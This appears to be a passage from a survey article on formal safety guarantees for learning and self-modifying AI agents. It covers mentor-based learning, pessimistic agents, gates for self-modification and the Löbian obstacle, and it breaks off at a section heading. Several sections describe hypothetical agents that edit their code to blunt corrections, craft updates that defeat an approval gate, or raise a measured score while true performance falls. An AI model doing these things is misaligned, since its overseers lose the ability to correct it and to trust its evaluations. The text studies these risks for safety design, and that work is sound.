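An agent meets the requirement with probability 1 if it always uses the reliable service, and with probability 0 if it always uses the faulty one. The faulty service has the same chance p of failing at each use, so however small p is, it is certain to fail eventually.

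The agent could first practise on a test version of both services that resets after each lockout. The chance that N test payments through the faulty service all go smoothly is (1 − p)^N. With a million payments and a p of one in a billion, this is 99.9%. If they all go smoothly, the agent has learned nothing that separates the two services, so it can only guess. More tests would eventually expose this fault, but for any number of tests, a fault with a small enough p would probably go undetected.

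Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that the same problem affects nearly every requirement in temporal logic. They call a requirement learnable if some algorithm, in every environment, has probability at least 1 − δ of finding a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose chance of meeting the requirement is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on unknown probabilities such as p.

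A requirement is learnable in this sense if and only if there is some fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run meets it. "The account stays open for the next 10,000 payments" is therefore learnable, but "the account is never locked" and "the agent eventually places the order" are not.

The proof uses pairs of environments much like the two payment services. Any algorithm that succeeds on both members of a pair needs at least

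log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on one of these pairs, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell. Someone who doesn't know p can't tell when the agent has practised enough.

A finite horizon removes the difficulty because a fault too rare to detect is also too rare to matter. Over 10,000 payments, a fault with a probability below one in a million per payment adds less than one percentage point to the total risk, so a company that accepts a 1% risk of error can ignore it. About three million tests would probably reveal any larger fault. This reasoning fails when the number of payments is unlimited, because even a very rare fault can then add up to a large risk.

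Extra knowledge about the environment can also make permanent requirements learnable. For example, it helps to know the smallest probability that any possible event can have. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses this minimum to rule events out. If an event hasn't occurred after enough tries, the learner concludes, at a chosen level of confidence, that it can't. If every possible event has a chance of at least one in 10,000, about 46,000 tries are enough for 99% confidence. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, give an algorithm whose sample size depends on a finite time horizon. Yang and colleagues explain that this horizon is the time the system takes to settle into a steady state, which engineers generally don't know.

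Another option is to change the requirement. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of temporal logic in which events matter less the later they occur. This makes learning possible, but it gives almost no weight to a lockout ten years away.

None of this helps much with fraud, because nobody can promise that every possible kind of fraud will happen at least once in 10,000 orders.

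### Exploring without a reset

In the example, the agent could practise on a service that reset after each lockout, but a deployed agent has no such reset. Much of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without that assumption.

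Cohen and colleagues consider agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every environment a computer could simulate, the reward the agent can expect from its current position approaches the most any agent could get from there. This condition is weak in one way, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it if no action would get it out. Their theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal rewards forever. Under that assumption, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means that from some point on the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated.

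The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything:

1. Take any plan, and suppose that the agent tries it exactly five times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps returning.
2. Imagine a world that behaves just like the real one, except that a sixth try brings the maximum reward forever. Everything the agent has seen fits this world too.
3. In the imaginary world, an agent that never makes the sixth try stays far below the best possible reward. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every world must therefore make the sixth try, and by the same argument the seventh and all later ones.
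4. If some plan has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, endless tries make its destruction certain.

One of the three remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he never ruled out that he was missing something wonderful.

The theorem is a reason not to require optimality in every possible world, but it doesn't prove that all learning agents destroy themselves. An agent that weighs the likely gain from exploring against the likely harm may eventually decide to stop, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. The theorem also allows a harmless outcome, since a shield can make an event inaccessible from the start. An agent behind the guard can try any plan without exceeding the budget.

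The agent needs another source of knowledge about dangers that no shield can recognise. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor, a trusted supervisor who chooses the action whenever the agent asks. The agent asks more often when it expects to learn more from the answer. Over time, it comes to perform at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero.

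### Asking for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out how much supervision an agent needs if a single mistake may be irreparable. At each step the agent sees a situation, such as an order and the offers for it, and either acts or asks a mentor, who always follows the same policy. Every action has a payoff μ, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before, or one minus the hazard. The product of the payoffs over T steps is therefore the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

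The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 97% chance, the regret is 2 percentage points.

The agent never sees the payoffs, only the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*, which means that an answer that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′

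|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant.

The first theorem shows that if the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of cases as T grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one.

A numerical example shows why. Let the situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, chosen by a coin toss before the agent starts. The risk of the wrong action rises from zero at the edges of the section to one in 20,000 in the middle, as local generalisation permits with L = 1. The agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, so there are at least 9,000 sections it never asks about, where it can only guess. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, each carrying an average risk of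 one in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

The agent fails because it can't use the mentor's answer in one section to predict the answer in the next. Real supervisors usually follow more regular policies. If a manager approves every order below a certain price, the agent can estimate the limit from a few answers. A standard measure of this regularity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the mentor's possible policies include every combination of answers. It is 10,000 in the example with sections but only 1 for the price rule, because no such rule approves the more expensive of two orders and rejects the cheaper one.

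The second theorem says that both the regret and the rate of asking go to zero as T grows, provided that the agent knows which policies the mentor might be following and that one of two conditions holds. Either the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't concentrate too heavily in a few places, or a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite. In the latter case, an adversary may choose every situation. The algorithm has two parts:

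- It gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following and acts on policies with high weights. At random times it asks the mentor, then lowers the weight of every policy that would have answered differently. This limits the number of mistakes.
- Before acting, it measures the distance to the nearest situation in which the mentor is known to choose the same action. If the distance is too large, it asks. This limits the risk from each mistake.

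If a single number describes each situation, mistakes grow as T^(1/3), while the risk from each shrinks as T^(−2/3). The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the quantities scale.

| Horizon T | Mistakes | Risk per mistake | Total extra risk | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3% |
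| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% |

Most guarantees in learning theory are much weaker. They ensure only that the average regret per step goes to zero, and an agent can meet this standard while its total losses grow like the square root of the number of steps. Such an agent might make 1,000 serious mistakes in a million steps and about 32,000 in a billion, even as the rate falls from one in 1,000 steps to about one in 32,000. This is acceptable if each mistake costs the company a discount, but not if any one of them could ruin it.

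### How far the promise reaches

The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it provides little assurance if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a constant chance of failing at each step is bound to fail eventually, so over a long enough horizon even an agent that was certain to fail would have almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe. If none exists, they say, it may be better not to deploy the system.

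The algorithm also needs the horizon, T, as an input, which it uses to set how often to ask and how close a familiar situation has to be. The first and last rows of the table therefore describe different agents, and the last is more cautious. If the company set up an agent for a million steps and left it running past that, it would keep making mistakes of the same size, and the risk would keep adding up.

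Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a standard trick removes the need to know T. The company runs the algorithm for one block of steps, restarts it with the settings for a block twice as long, and keeps doubling. The total risk then depends on the length of the first block. If the first block lasts a million steps, the scaling in the table gives an extra risk of 1% for that block, 0.8% for the next, 0.6% for the one after, and about 5% for all blocks together, however many there are. With a first block of about 110 million steps, the total for all time would be about 1%. If the first block is very short, the early blocks alone may carry an unacceptable risk.

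So a learning agent can, in theory, have hazards with a finite sum, but only with a mentor who never fails and stays available forever. The agent asks the mentor for help less and less often, but it never stops asking.

The assumption about similar situations is also hard to meet. Suppose a fraudster sends a copy of a genuine invoice with a different account number. By most measures of distance the two invoices are almost identical, but only the genuine one is safe to pay. Local generalisation holds only if the measure places them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the whole measure, but it has to recognise reliably when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues describe this as a major open problem.

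The results also depend on how many numbers describe each situation. With ten instead of one, under the 2024 formulas, the agent asks at 72% of its first million steps and still has an extra risk of about 50%. Describing an order with its emails, prices and delivery terms would take far more than ten numbers.

The 2025 paper's main contribution is to allow for actions that affect later situations. The earlier theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't penalise an agent for getting itself into a worse position. Suppose one action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever. An agent that chooses the second at the first step can still perform as well as anyone could from then on. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the total rewards from two separate runs with the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor.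 They prove that the agent's shortfall and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than T.

The proof shows that the shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times the agent's regret in the catastrophe problem. If that regret shrinks to zero, the average shortfall per step does too. The guarantee covers the agent's usefulness as well as its safety. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation and assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about its situation.

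Some companies won't have a suitable mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining is always safe but brings no reward. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to find out when acting would bring a reward, and its average regret can't go to zero.

### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that avoids dangers nobody has thought of, so it doesn't need a list of them. The agent considers many models of the world and weights each by how well that model has predicted events so far. At each step, it takes the models with the highest weights until they cover a share β of the total, such as 99%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across these models. It asks a mentor for help when the mentor seems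 likely to earn much more reward, or when every plan earns nothing in the worst case.

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the agent sending money to a private account. The theorem says that the agent never causes E for the first time, at any step, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

Here w is the weight the agent initially gave to a model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, evidence can't distinguish this zero-reward model from the true one, so their weights stay in proportion. A close relative of Ville's inequality shows that the true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so the same holds for the zero-reward model until E happens. If β is high enough, the agent therefore probably keeps the zero-reward model among those it considers. Any plan that causes E then earns no reward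 in the worst case, so the agent chooses another plan or asks.

This guarantee holds indefinitely, with the agent keeping the same β and a single bound covering every step. The probability that the agent asks the mentor for help also goes to zero, and its rewards eventually at least match the mentor's, though Cohen and Hutter can't say how long this takes.

However, the agent has to be extremely pessimistic. If w is one in a million, the company needs a β of 99.999999% to keep the chance of E below 1%. The weights of all the models add up to 1, so for any fixed β, only finitely many pessimistic models have enough weight to give a meaningful bound. The theorem may therefore give no protection against an elaborate danger that the agent considers very unlikely from the start. It also covers only the first time an event happens. If the mentor once sends money to a private account by mistake,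 doing so is no longer unprecedented, and the agent may do the same.

The theorem also requires the true world to be among the agent's models. A set of models large enough to make this plausible is far too large for any computer to handle, and Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal to approximate. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related design with one or more mentors. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's estimate of its future reward falls too low, and also at random, less and less often. The agent is meant to learn to perform well without doing anything that all its mentors would avoid.

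### Staying teachable

All these guarantees assume a fixed learning rule. An agent that can edit its own code might alter when it asks for help or how much an answer affects it, and the theorems would then no longer apply.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that such an agent must behave well now and stay *teachable*. A teachable agent can still take in corrections and apply them to new cases after any series of permitted changes to itself. They worry that an agent could lose this ability without intending to resist correction. Suppose the purchasing agent learns from both its savings and corrections by staff. Corrections often forbid a cheap purchase, so edits that reduce their influence tend to raise its measured savings. After many such edits, the agent still accepts every correction, but its later decisions hardly change.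 Tests of its current behaviour might not reveal this.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment offers little support. They trained one small classifier up to a fixed limit and another well beyond it, then gave both the same corrections. Accuracy before the corrections was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The corrections improved results on new examples by 0.0050 in the first classifier and 0.0044 in the second, but the reported spread for each was more than 0.003, much larger than the difference between the two improvements. Neither classifier edited its own learning rule, and they call the study a toy illustration. Research they cite on ordinary neural networks is more persuasive, because it shows that networks can lose the ability to learn from new experience during long training.

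The argument doesn't depend on the experiment. A learning guarantee holds only while the rule it describes is in place, so someone has to check that each edit preserves the conditions the guarantee depends on. The agent's log can't show this, because it records how the agent behaved, not how it would have responded to a correction that nobody gave. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the modified agent a standard set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. They call the minimum acceptable response a learnability floor, and the company would reject any edit that took the response below it.

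Teachability has limits as a safety measure. A correction comes too late if the agent has already made an irreparable mistake. An agent that learns readily from staff may also learn readily from an attacker who poses as staff, so the company has to protect the channel through which corrections arrive. It also has to keep the program that enforces the floor out of the agent's reach, like the guard, because an agent that can edit that program can remove the floor.

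## Can a gate approve an endless series of self-modifications safely?

Some agents already propose changes to themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, edits its own code and uses test results to decide which edits to build on. A *gate* decides whether each proposed change takes effect. If the changes never end, small risks of error add up, as they do with individual actions. A gate can avoid errors by rejecting almost every change, but then the agent stops improving.

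### Changes that cannot touch the guard

The budget doesn't need a gate, because the guard's proof covers every future version of the agent, as long as no self-modification can alter the guard.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, prove a general version of this. They fix a *ceiling*, the set of effects that the user has authorised, and show that no change to the agent can produce an effect outside it if four conditions hold:

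- Every effect that matters passes through a monitor.
- The request the monitor checks covers everything the action will really do.
- Any authority the agent hands to other agents also stays within the ceiling.
- The agent cannot alter the monitor.

The real effects then lie within the requested effects, which lie within what the monitor currently allows, which lies within the ceiling. This chain doesn't depend on how the agent works, so it holds after any number of changes to the agent.

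The second condition is easy to break. For example, a new version of the agent could pay 20 for a subscription that then charges the company's account 20 every month, while the guard records only the first payment.

The fourth condition means the guard has to run somewhere the agent can't write to, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes. Engineers have built systems with this separation. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent whose core software rejects any edit that alters a protected file by even one byte. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine with machine-checked proofs that hold for any starting state and runs of any length. One proof shows that the engine denies every connection to a host outside an approved list.

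In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) lets an agent edit only its policy rules. Edits that make the rules stricter take effect automatically, but a person must approve any that loosen them. Soni kept the core safety rules unchanged through six releases, although the exhaustive check supporting them covers a simplified 291-state model, not the full software.

These protections cover only what passes through the interface. Zhang and Zhang point out that their theorem doesn't show that an action serves the user's intent. After a bad update, the purchasing agent could spend the whole 1,000 on useless goods. A protected component can also be wrong. In the Infinity Machine, two of the operator's grading programs were exploitable for a full round before anyone fixed them.

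### Two conditions for a gate

For requirements that depend on the agent's own judgement, such as recognising fraud, a gate has to assess the changes themselves. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks what this requires over an endless series. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposal if it is unsafe, and tₙ the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

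- δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite.

The second condition excludes gates that in effect stop accepting anything.

Scrivens is wrong to write that the first condition makes the system "almost surely safe". As with hazards, a finite sum gives only a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change, as long as no single δₙ equals 1. The number of unsafe acceptances is finite with probability 1, but even the first could be a disaster. Scrivens's companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), states the condition correctly. To be confident of avoiding any unsafe acceptance, a company needs the sum to be small as well as finite.

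### Why the two conditions conflict

Suppose the gate sees only a summary of each change, such as its scores on some tests, and that safe and unsafe changes can produce the same summaries. Scrivens derives a limit on such gates as follows:

1. Let A be the set of summaries the gate accepts. Then δ is the probability that an unsafe change has a summary in A, and t is the same probability for a safe change.
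2. Let L(x) be how many times likelier summary x is for a safe change than for an unsafe one. Then t is the total of L(x) over A, with each x weighted by its probability among unsafe changes.
3. If L never exceeded some number C, it would follow that t ≤ Cδ. Often L has no maximum. But if the average of L^α among unsafe changes is finite for some α > 1, a standard result called Hölder's inequality gives

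t ≤ C δ^β

where β = 1 − 1/α and C is that average raised to the power 1/α.

4. Now suppose δₙ is at most c/n^p, with p > 1, so that the first condition holds. Then tₙ is at most a constant divided by n^(pβ). If α can be larger than p/(p − 1), then pβ is above 1, and the tₙ have a finite sum.

So if the false acceptance rate falls like 1/n², for example, then with probability 1 the gate accepts only finitely many safe changes. Scrivens assumes that the two distributions of summaries stay the same throughout.

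The theorem doesn't show that every gate of this kind must fail. Its argument breaks down at step 4 for a schedule such as 1/(n ln² n), starting from n = 2, because the sum of the terms is finite but becomes infinite if each term is raised to a power below 1. Scrivens concedes that the best possible gate may satisfy both conditions on such a schedule. It does if the summaries of safe and unsafe changes follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, because t then exceeds δ by a factor that grows faster than any power of ln n.

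Scrivens's results for finite horizons don't depend on the schedule. For two bell curves whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart, a gate with a total risk budget B over N proposals can accept on average at most

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

safe changes, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table uses B = 1 and Δ = 1 and counts acceptances as if every proposal were safe.

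| Proposals | Most that a gate using summaries can accept | A verifier that accepts half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 500,000 |

A budget of 1 is generous because it allows one unsafe acceptance on average if every proposal is unsafe. With a budget of 0.01, the same formula gives about two useful acceptances in a million proposals.

### Buying more evidence

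These figures depend heavily on Δ, which measures how well the gate's information separates safe changes from unsafe ones. With Δ = 4 and a budget of 1, the limit for a million proposals is about 226,000 instead of 87. A gate can often improve its information by running more tests.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gate that does this. It compares each new version with the current one and accepts it only if the tests show an improvement. The kth comparison may wrongly accept with probability at most

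αₖ = ε/(k(k + 1))

These allowances add up to ε, so the chance of ever accepting a version that is no better is at most ε. If the new version's average score is higher by μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gate accepts it with probability at least 1 − b when the number of tests exceeds

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/b))²

With ε = 0.05, b = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, the first comparison needs about 2,400 tests and the millionth about 9,900. The number of tests grows so slowly that a gate can keep its total risk at 5% and still accept at least 90% of improvements of size μ. Scrivens's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem assumes that the gate's information about each change stays equally good.

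The conflict returns if the number of tests is capped. In one calculation by Wu, Yin and colleagues, a gate limited to 512 tests per comparison had a 24% chance of accepting an improvement of 0.1 on the first comparison, 5% on the tenth and 1% on the fortieth. They also prove that the gate accepts only finitely many changes if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from any one comparison can favour a change.

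A gate that requires each change to improve a score will eventually need more tests per change, because a score between 0 and 1 can't rise by 0.1 more than ten times, and detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many tests. A gate that tests only for harm avoids this problem if safe changes stay well below the limit on harm, but it still needs fresh, representative tests forever. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the resources needed for verification and evaluation determine how far such a system can improve.

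*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) proposes a less strict gate, which limits the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. This lets more improvements through, but if even 1% of accepted changes are bad, the number of bad changes will grow without limit as the series continues. The gate might suit a company that can undo each bad change, but not one that a single bad change could ruin.

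### Proving that nearby systems are safe

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts a change only if it can prove the result safe. The method treats a system's weights as a point in space. Engineers verify that one point is safe and measure its margin m, the distance between the system's behaviour and unsafe behaviour. If moving the weights by a distance d changes the behaviour by at most L × d, every point closer than m/L is also safe. The gate therefore only has to measure the distance from the verified point to the new weights. It accepts the change if that distance is less than m/L, so δ is zero.

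The theorem does not apply to the ball, even though the ball is itself a yes-or-no rule, because the theorem requires safe and unsafe changes to overlap in all the information available to the gate, and the ball contains no unsafe changes. The difference lies in what information the gate has about each change, though Scrivens presents it as a difference between classifying and verifying.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, by changing 147,456 weights in a small add-on. All 50 random changes sampled inside the ball were safe, and the gate's acceptance rate was 35%. However, "safe" meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. A model that predicts text well can still leak bank details. L was also estimated from random probes and multiplied by five for caution, so δ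 is zero only if that estimate is high enough. The 50 safe samples can't show that it is, because they are compatible with an unsafe share of up to about 6%.

The companion paper repeats the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights. The safety check used 50 prompts covering five types of attack. The ball accepted 151 of 200 training steps, but the final model failed the check.

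The verifier's 500,000 acceptances in a million proposals depend on the assumption that half of all proposals fall inside the ball. For a simulated robot controller with 240 weights, Scrivens achieved this rate by making the proposed changes about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had to classify. At the classifiers' scale, fewer than one proposal in a million would fall inside the ball.

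The second condition also concerns how many changes are accepted, not how much progress they make. Inside a single ball, a system could accept changes forever without moving further than m/L from where it started. To go further, engineers have to verify a new point and draw a new ball around it. Scrivens did this ten times with a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles. As training pushed the arm's controller towards the limits, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 and the radius of the ball from 0.084 to 0.005. The first five rounds moved the controller 0.29 from its starting point, and the next five only 0.03 further. In a version without obstacles, the margin grew.

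In one of five runs with obstacles, the gate made 6 false acceptances in 400 checks, so an estimate used to set the radius was wrong. A gate like this could safely approve an endless series of modifications if each new ball had a proven bound, but nothing ensures that the balls stay large enough to be useful.

### An update that depends on the verdict

So far, the proposals have come from fixed distributions, but a capable agent might design its proposals around the gate. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) examine the extreme case. They score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on a particular input, and 0 if it outputs anything else or never finishes. The current system scores 0, and the gate may be any program that always reaches a verdict. The proposed update runs the gate on itself as the proposed replacement, then does the opposite of what the verdict implies,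 like the program D in the halting problem proof. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects.

The update is bad if the gate accepts it and good if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. (Kleene proved that a program can refer to its own text in this way.) No gate can therefore accept all genuine improvements and nothing else. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result nearly restates Rice's theorem, which Gumbau Mezquita also applied to self-modification. The proof by Moser's group adds an explicit example of an update that exploits the gate.

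Finding just one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one is easier than judging every proposal, but no program can always do this either, even if it can read the code that generates the list. The list can consist of copies of the current system and one update that outputs 0 if the program picks it and 1 otherwise, so the update is an improvement only if the program doesn't pick it.

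Several other ways out also fail:

- *A gate that flips coins.* Suppose the gate always finishes and is wrong at most a third of the time on any proposal. A computer could then simulate every sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict, which would give a gate that is never wrong.
- *A hidden gate.* An agent that can't read the gate's code can't deliberately build the update, but the update still exists. The agent may also learn to predict the gate from its past verdicts.
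- *A gate with a memory.* For each state of its memory, there is an update that defeats it.

The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program of this kind, but they also don't show that a person would do better than such a program.

### When the score rises and the system gets worse

The self-referential update fails under a time limit. Suppose a system scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals. The gate can run every proposal for T steps and pick one that beats the current system. An update that ran this gate inside itself would score 0, because the gate takes more than T steps.

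The gate is now always right about the measured score, but the company cares about the true score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the two move in opposite directions. Here is their construction with ten tasks, where a slow answer is correct but arrives after the time limit:

| Version | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
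| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the five updates speeds up one task and ruins another that the gate already counted as a failure. The measured score rises every time, so the gate accepts all of them, and together they halve the system's true score. None of the updates refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it.

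The purchasing agent could drift in the same way. Suppose the company scores each version by how many products arrive during a 30-day trial. An update could switch one product to a faster supplier and stop ordering another that used to arrive after 40 days. The score would go up, but the company would eventually receive fewer of the products it needed.

Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. A 60-day trial would expose this update, but not one whose harm appears after 90 days. They do not establish how fast the true score can fall when the agent adapts to the evaluation schedule.

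### What a sound gate gives up

Moser and colleagues rule out only a gate that is both sound and complete. Either property is possible alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A sound gate that is more useful than rejecting everything requires a proof that each proposal is an improvement, and checks the proof with a fixed program. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is based on this idea.

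A gate that requires proof of improvement misses infinitely many real improvements, just as any sound proof method leaves infinitely many safe programs without a proof. Proving that an update beats the current system requires proving that the current system never outputs 1, which may be true because that system runs forever.

A gate can reject infinitely many good updates and still accept infinitely many others. For example, the simple budget checker, which requires an exact copy of the guard, could approve an endless series of updates with no risk to the budget.

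Requiring proof is much more restrictive for a condition such as "the new version is no worse at spotting fraud". Nobody knows how to prove this about a language model, so a gate that required a proof would reject every new model. The company would have to rely on statistical tests, which leave some risk and can miss problems they don't cover.

The agent must not be able to change any of these gates. In the design by Wu, Yin and colleagues, no accepted change may alter the tests, the acceptance rule or the record of the remaining risk budget. Approval under the old rule doesn't justify replacing that rule, so a company that wants a better gate needs a separate argument that the new one is trustworthy.

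## Can a system prove that its successors will be safe?

An agent that proved each change safe before making it might not need a separate gate to approve its changes. It could even replace the program that searches for the proofs, if it first proved that the replacement was an improvement. But two theorems of mathematical logic are obstacles to building such an agent in the obvious way.

### The Gödel machine

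*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a system that runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the outside world in whatever way its designers choose. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's initial code and a utility function, which scores outcomes.

The machine searches for a new program and a proof of a *target theorem*, which states that switching to the new program now has higher expected utility than keeping the old code and searching further. When it finds such a pair, it switches. The new program may then rewrite the proof searcher too.

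"Searching further" covers every better program that the search might find later, so the machine never makes a change when waiting would be worth more. Schmidhuber proves this assuming that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. He answers the worry that a later change might be destructive by arguing that a proof of the target theorem already accounts for every later change that the present one makes possible. He accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove.

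### Why a theory cannot vouch for itself

A *theory* here means a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC is the standard theory of sets. Suppose the purchasing agent installs a new version of itself only if it can prove in some theory T that everything the new version does will be safe. The new version follows the same rule, so it acts only when it has a proof in T that the action is safe. The natural argument for installing it goes like this:

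1. The new version takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action the new version takes is safe.

The agent can establish step 1 by reading the new version's code. It can't replace step 2 by checking each future action in advance, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report by Fallenstein and Soares, calls this the Vingean principle.

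Step 2 fails because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list cannot prove its own consistency. One instance of step 2 is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. A theory that proved step 2 in full would therefore be inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, including that every action is safe.

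The agent might try to get by with less, by assuming only that T's proofs about safety are correct. Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out as well. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "not φ" to T as an axiom, and call the larger theory T⁺. It follows in T⁺ that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, then T⁺ is consistent, because a contradiction derived from "not φ" would amount to a proof of φ. This reasoning also works inside T⁺, so T⁺ proves its own consistency.
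4. By Gödel's theorem, T⁺ is inconsistent. "Not φ" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

Let φ be the statement "paying the whole budget to this stranger is safe". By Löb's theorem, if the theory T proves that φ is true whenever T proves φ, then T proves φ. The same holds for the corresponding statement about any other action.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component may suggest another action, which the agent takes only if it has a proof that the action is at least as good as the default. People who believe the theory used in the proofs can see that this design is safe. But the agent cannot use the same argument to approve a successor with the same design and theory, even if the change is harmless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff,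 who studied this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents (agents that approve successors like themselves), named it the *Löbian obstacle*.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face this problem too. To prove that switching to new code is better than carrying on, the machine must prove something about what it would do if it carried on. It can't prove that its own theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that it would later act on a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it might then adopt any plan, including, by luck, the best one. The machine therefore can't prove that switching is strictly better.

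That conclusion is too broad. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine earns its reward by pressing a lever but begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that it should start pressing at once, because no later plan can make up for the missed presses. The obstacle blocks rewrites that the machine can justify only by relying on proofs it hasn't yet seen. These include most of the interesting ones, such as the machine replacing itself with a better Gödel machine.

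### Chains of theories

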